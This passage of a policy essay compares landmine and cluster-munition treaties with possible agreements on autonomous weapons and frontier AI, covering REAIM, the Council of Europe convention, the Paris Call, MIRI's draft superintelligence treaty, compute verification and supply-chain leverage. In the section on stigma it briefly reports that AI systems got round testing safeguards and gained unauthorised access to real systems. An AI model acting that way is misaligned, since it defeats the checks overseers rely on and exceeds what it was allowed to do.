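A treaty would still have some value. Most humanitarian law regulates conduct and has no inspectors, as Mexico pointed out during the landmine talks. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable. A treaty could build on this by requiring a named officer to authorise each use within limits of time, area and target. This would give courts and military lawyers a rule to apply in countries that take such rules seriously, but it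 would do much less to restrain governments that don't.

Autonomous weapons differ from landmines most in their military value. The ICRC could recruit officers to say that anti-personnel mines hardly mattered, but it would struggle to find officers who would say the same of autonomous weapons. Jamming has made it difficult to keep a radio link to a drone near the front, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more useful than one that cannot. States outside the landmine and cluster munitions bans refrained from using those weapons mainly when they had little need for them, so stigma alone is unlikely to restrain Russia, the United States or Israel. Countries that left the mine ban out of fear of Russia would think carefully before giving up another weapon that Russia keeps.

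Stigma has worked best on manufacturers and exporters, but pressure on them may also fail here. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. Most of the parts have civilian uses, so a manufacturer would not be giving up an obviously military product like the cluster bombs that Textron gave up.

Sources disagree about how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites growing reports of their deployment, and Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine. But activists told ABC News that armed drones have struck targets independently only in select instances and that a widespread rollout hasn't happened. NPR reports that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, by the UN's count, but adds that humans still control such weapons, if remotely,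 so the figure is evidence about drones in general. If full autonomy is still rare, the ICRC's argument for acting early is stronger, though the precedent of blinding lasers was an easy case because armies gave up so little by renouncing them.

A ban limited to autonomous weapons designed to target people would fit the landmine model better than a broader one. The mine ban outlawed anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and a treaty could similarly prohibit weapons that target people and only regulate systems that attack missiles, vehicles or ships. Stop Killer Robots complains that the CCW talks have neglected the ethical problem of weapons designed to target people. Armies would give up less than under a broader ban, and the rule would be easier to explain to the public. Compliance would still be hard to check, because whether a weapon targets people would depend on its software.

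### The non-binding route

A political declaration might keep the great powers involved if binding rules drive them away. The main test of this idea is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. At these summits, governments discuss military AI and endorse voluntary principles. The discussions cover much more than autonomous weapons, including the use of AI in planning and intelligence.

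About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first summit in The Hague. A similar number backed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed, but the United States and China did not. Although signing created no legal duty, both of the leading military AI powers had stopped signing within three years of the first summit.

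One summit is weak evidence, because a government may refuse a declaration over who wrote it or what else is happening at the time. The United States has supported voluntary rules when it was in charge of them. In 2023 it issued its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty states endorsed. Nine months after A Coruña, it also proposed a voluntary text in Geneva.

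The American record therefore suggests that the United States objects to other states' rules in general, binding or not. Russia goes further and voted in 2024 against even the General Assembly's broad resolution on military AI. In the CCW talks of 2027 and 2028, the majority will face pressure to accept a non-binding agreement so that more states join. After A Coruña, it has little reason to do so unless Washington and Moscow first commit to specific limits they would accept in return.

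## AI agreements without the leading AI powers

The United States and China stayed out of the latest declaration on military AI. They have also largely stayed out of agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Other governments have gone ahead with one treaty and several declarations. None of these limits how powerful a system a company may build, though researchers have drafted treaties that would.

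### What the willing states have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign, Irish Tech News reported. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

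The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

The convention mostly doesn't cover frontier AI anyway. Article 3 leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could train a dangerous model and stay outside the treaty until the model was ready for release. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", the option that Ukraine chose in a declaration recorded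 in the Dutch Treaty Database. This option was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. As with the Arms Trade Treaty, the negotiators softened the text for the United States, which then signed but did not ratify it.

The next attempt came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who had announced the free-standing talks on cluster munitions as foreign minister in 2006. On 21 September 2026 he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. The first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the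 European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

A core group seems to be forming around this appeal. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied "We're in" within ten minutes of Støre's invitation, and that he was also discussing regulation with President Emmanuel Macron of France. But in 2006 Støre invited only countries prepared to negotiate binding law. The 2026 appeal requires much less, and Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates could all support it without committing to a treaty.

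Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 was open to companies as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

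The signatories promised to work on a common method of evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, a stage that the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out. But the promises are not legally binding, and developers promised to support external evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

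At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and urged states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service used the weaker phrase "begin discussions". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres did not say whether it should be binding. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

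In the General Assembly's 2026 high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). If most of them backed a treaty text, the Assembly could adopt it by vote, but the vote would not bind the United States or China.

### Drafts with binding limits

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects AI to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delay, possibly of decades, in creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the agreement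 as the first two members of its Executive Council. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could admit more members.

The draft limits the computation used to train AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would stop companies from training a new model on that scale. Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

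Outsiders would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and eventually take other action to disrupt the project. This is much harsher than the landmine and cluster munitions bans, which rely on persuading outsiders.

The draft brings back the consensus rule for inspections of suspected sites, which need the consent of the whole Executive Council. As written, this seems to let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still use satellites and spies to check on the other, and the draft forbids interference with such methods, but satellite images of a building reveal little about the software running inside it.

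Earlier plans had similar aims. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers renounce superintelligence, verify one another's compliance and put economic pressure on states that continue to develop it, including the superpowers. The pressure would increase as more countries joined. This plan is the closest of these drafts to the landmine model because the United States and China would not have to take part at the start. It therefore depends on how much the middle powers can withhold from states that continue.

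### Two countries and everyone else

Frontier AI is concentrated in fewer countries than landmines ever were. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the systems they tracked, and China about 15 per cent. Their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a treaty among all the other countries would probably cover only a small part of the computing power used for frontier AI.

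The concentration of frontier AI training also has an advantage, because two governments and a few companies could stop most of it by agreement, whereas dozens of countries produced landmines. But neither government has to do what other countries ask.

Any given level of capability also does not stay concentrated for long. Sebastian Raschka calculated that in early December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese halt. A coalition of other states could therefore help by promising not to catch up,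 but this would restrain future developers while the present ones continued.

### What kind of harm

The value of an AI agreement without the leading AI powers depends on the harm it addresses. Some harms from AI are additive, so a country that keeps unsafe systems out of its hospitals or limits automated disinformation at home benefits its people even if its neighbours do nothing. The Council of Europe's convention deals mostly with harms of this kind, so it can do some good without China.

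MIRI's draft treats superintelligence as a weakest-link harm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that one comparable failure with superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, a ban that leaves out the United States and China would hardly reduce the danger. This situation resembles the earlier example in which two large holders caused most of the risk.

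The main counter-argument is that defenders will have powerful AI too, so one reckless developer would not necessarily be fatal. This is more convincing for cyberattacks, where a bank can use the same kind of system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Scher and colleagues reply that defences take time to install and that some attacks, perhaps with engineered pathogens, may stay cheaper than any defence. Nobody can settle this from the record of weapons treaties. A government that believes the weakest-link view should not expect a treaty of willing states to protect it, though it would have less reason to want a worldwide ban if it rejected that view.

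### Stigma and software

Campaigners against landmines could show people the weapon and a child it had injured. There is no comparable object for AI, since the same model may help both a student and a hacker. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, mostly for harmless things, so campaigners against AI as such would be asking people to condemn something they like.

Stigma can attach to an act rather than a whole technology. Most people who use medicines still object to secret experiments on patients, and they could come to see the release of an untested frontier model, or a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence, in a similar way. There are early signs of a campaign against such acts. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.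 More than sixty organisations and experts have called for a moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

Stigma worked best on the manufacturers of landmines and cluster munitions, and frontier AI also comes from companies that care about customers, staff and investors. Several of the largest signed the Paris Call, which shows that they want to be seen as responsible. However, cluster bombs were a sideline for Textron, but frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors who sold their AI shares on principle would also give up far more than those who stopped financing landmines.

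Visible harm may matter more than any campaign. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal cites AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A serious accident could create a stigma quickly, but for weakest-link harm the stigma might come too late.

### Checking compliance

It is easier to check how companies train frontier models than whether a drone waits for human approval. To an inspector, training looks more like nuclear enrichment than like software, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make, and data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them.

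The limits in MIRI's draft illustrate both how this would work and how it could fail. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ half-precision operations a second. Suppose somebody runs 16 of them, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, at half that speed. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁴ would take

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

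That would be slow enough to be reassuring if algorithms stayed the same, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months, and after four years in about 18 days. The draft bans research as well as large training runs because otherwise the parties would have to keep lowering the limits until inspectors had to check ordinary computers.

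The research ban is the hardest part to verify. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. They concede that a few people working on a different approach with common hardware might escape notice. Inspectors also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

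A coalition without the United States and China could inspect only its own members, and most of the relevant data centres would be elsewhere. It could still test finished models that companies wanted to sell to its members, which would require the developers' cooperation but not the US government's consent.

### What the willing states could withhold

Some of the states that want rules for AI supply things the leading AI powers need, whereas the core group behind the landmine treaty had nothing the American or Russian army needed. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. If these suppliers acted together, they could slow frontier AI development in both the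 United States and China.

They would not stop it at once, because companies would keep the chips they already had. But the field relies on rapid growth in computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled about every nine months. At that rate, 18 months without new chips would leave the largest systems with about a quarter of the performance they would otherwise have had.

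But the United States has leverage over the same suppliers. ASML's machines contain American components, and American export law reaches many foreign products made with American technology. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China at American urging, which is poor evidence that it would restrict sales to the United States. Leverage over China is also likely to shrink. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

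Market access is easier to use as leverage, because a country can close its market without a chip maker's cooperation. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling their products. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency and would make this "a condition of the sale". Barbados alone could not impose that on OpenAI, but a large bloc might. The EU already does something similar through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models on its market to assess and reduce systemic risks, wherever the developers are based.

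The United States can retaliate here too. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A condition on sales also applies only to models that companies want to sell. A developer could use its strongest system privately, for research or to build the next one, without losing European customers.

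Talent gives the willing states the least leverage. Many leading researchers come from countries that want stricter rules, but democracies cannot order their citizens home, and higher pay in California would draw back many who left. A welcoming country might attract researchers who worry about safety, but that would leave the riskiest projects to people without that concern.

### Washington and Beijing

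The American government has given the willing states little encouragement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later Trump gathered executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In November 2026 Bloomberg quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's dangers needed careful management. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he had heard from Trump that only beating China mattered.

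China prefers to discuss AI in forums where developing countries have a voice and in ones it has started itself. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host the headquarters in Shanghai. China is not part of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal and is not on the published lists of the Paris Call's signatories. It has not offered to limit the training of its own models. Its support for international governance is therefore compatible with an agreement on standards and aid, but gives little indication of whether it would accept inspectors.

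The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no way to check compliance, and it required neither side to give up anything it wanted. It does show that the two countries can agree on a common rule despite their rivalry.

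### Three possible designs

| Design | Who has to join | Suitable condition for entry into force | Treatment of outsiders | Nearest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by states without the capability | Any willing states | A fixed number of ratifications | Stigma and persuasion | Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 |
| American and Chinese agreement, open to others | The United States and China | Ratification by both | Loss of chips, then sanctions | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
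| Coalition that sets conditions for access | Large markets or key suppliers | Ratification by states with a set share of the market or supply | Loss of customers, chips or equipment | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

A ban adopted by states without the capability to build the banned AI would be the easiest agreement to reach, but the least likely to change what American and Chinese companies do. Most of its parties would be giving up something they could not build anyway. Supporters usually argue that it would create a norm and a finished text that the leading powers could join later, as China joined the Arms Trade Treaty. But that treaty only required China to accept risk assessments for arms sales. An AI ban would require it to give up a technology it considers central to its economy and armed forces, which is much closer to nuclear disarmament.

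The ban could have more effect if it forbade parties to host or assist banned work, as the nuclear ban does. Companies build large data centres wherever they find land, electricity and money. OpenAI announced projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and both governments supported the September appeal. A ban on hosting frontier training would cost these countries investment, so joining it would show how serious they were. The companies could build in Texas instead, at higher cost or after some delay.

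**An agreement between the United States and China** is the only one of the three that would cover most of the danger from the start. In 1963, after years of failed talks on a complete ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to agree to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They opened the treaty to all states, and more than a hundred signed. France and China refused, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

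The three governments could move so quickly because they banned the tests each could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. An American and Chinese agreement on AI might likewise begin with the largest data centres and leave smaller clusters and research for later. This would be weaker than MIRI's plan, and Scher and colleagues would regard it as inadequate because better algorithms would keep shifting progress to places the agreement did not cover. But neither government has shown any interest in the full plan, and Scher and colleagues themselves suggest working up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

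Other countries might object to being governed by two powers. Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and MIRI's draft gives nearly all the important decisions to an Executive Council with two initial members. The 1963 treaty had a similar imbalance, since it could not be amended without the consent of its three original parties. For weakest-link harm, the imbalance is worth accepting, because a treaty that gave every state an equal vote but did not include the United States or China would protect small states less.

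**A coalition that sets conditions for access** is the only design that willing states could start on their own and that might still affect the leading developers. The Montreal Protocol used this method with American support, but no coalition has used it to bring the United States into an arms agreement.

A dispute over aircraft emissions is a better guide to what might happen. From 2012 the EU wanted foreign airlines to pay for the carbon dioxide from all flights to and from its airports. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government do the same. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents before it had to collect the money. It backed down when both powers resisted, even though it had a huge market and its rule applied equally to everyone.

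A coalition on AI would be more likely to succeed if it asked for less. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have already promised in the Paris Call to disclose known risks, support some outside evaluation and be able to shut models down. If those promises became conditions of sale, these companies would lose little, and they would benefit because Google and Meta would have to follow the same rules. They might lobby for the conditions in Washington, as American chemical companies did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. They would be far less likely to support a limit on training.

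Supplies would be harder to organise than markets, partly because Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, is not a UN member, and China would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. The World Trade Organization got round this by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory. A chip agreement could do the same, but Taiwan would still have to decide whether to withhold chips from the United States, which it relies on to help it resist a Chinese invasion. A coalition that wants results soon would do better to begin with conditions on sales, and with Europe and Japan, than to count on an embargo that Taiwan could hardly risk joining.
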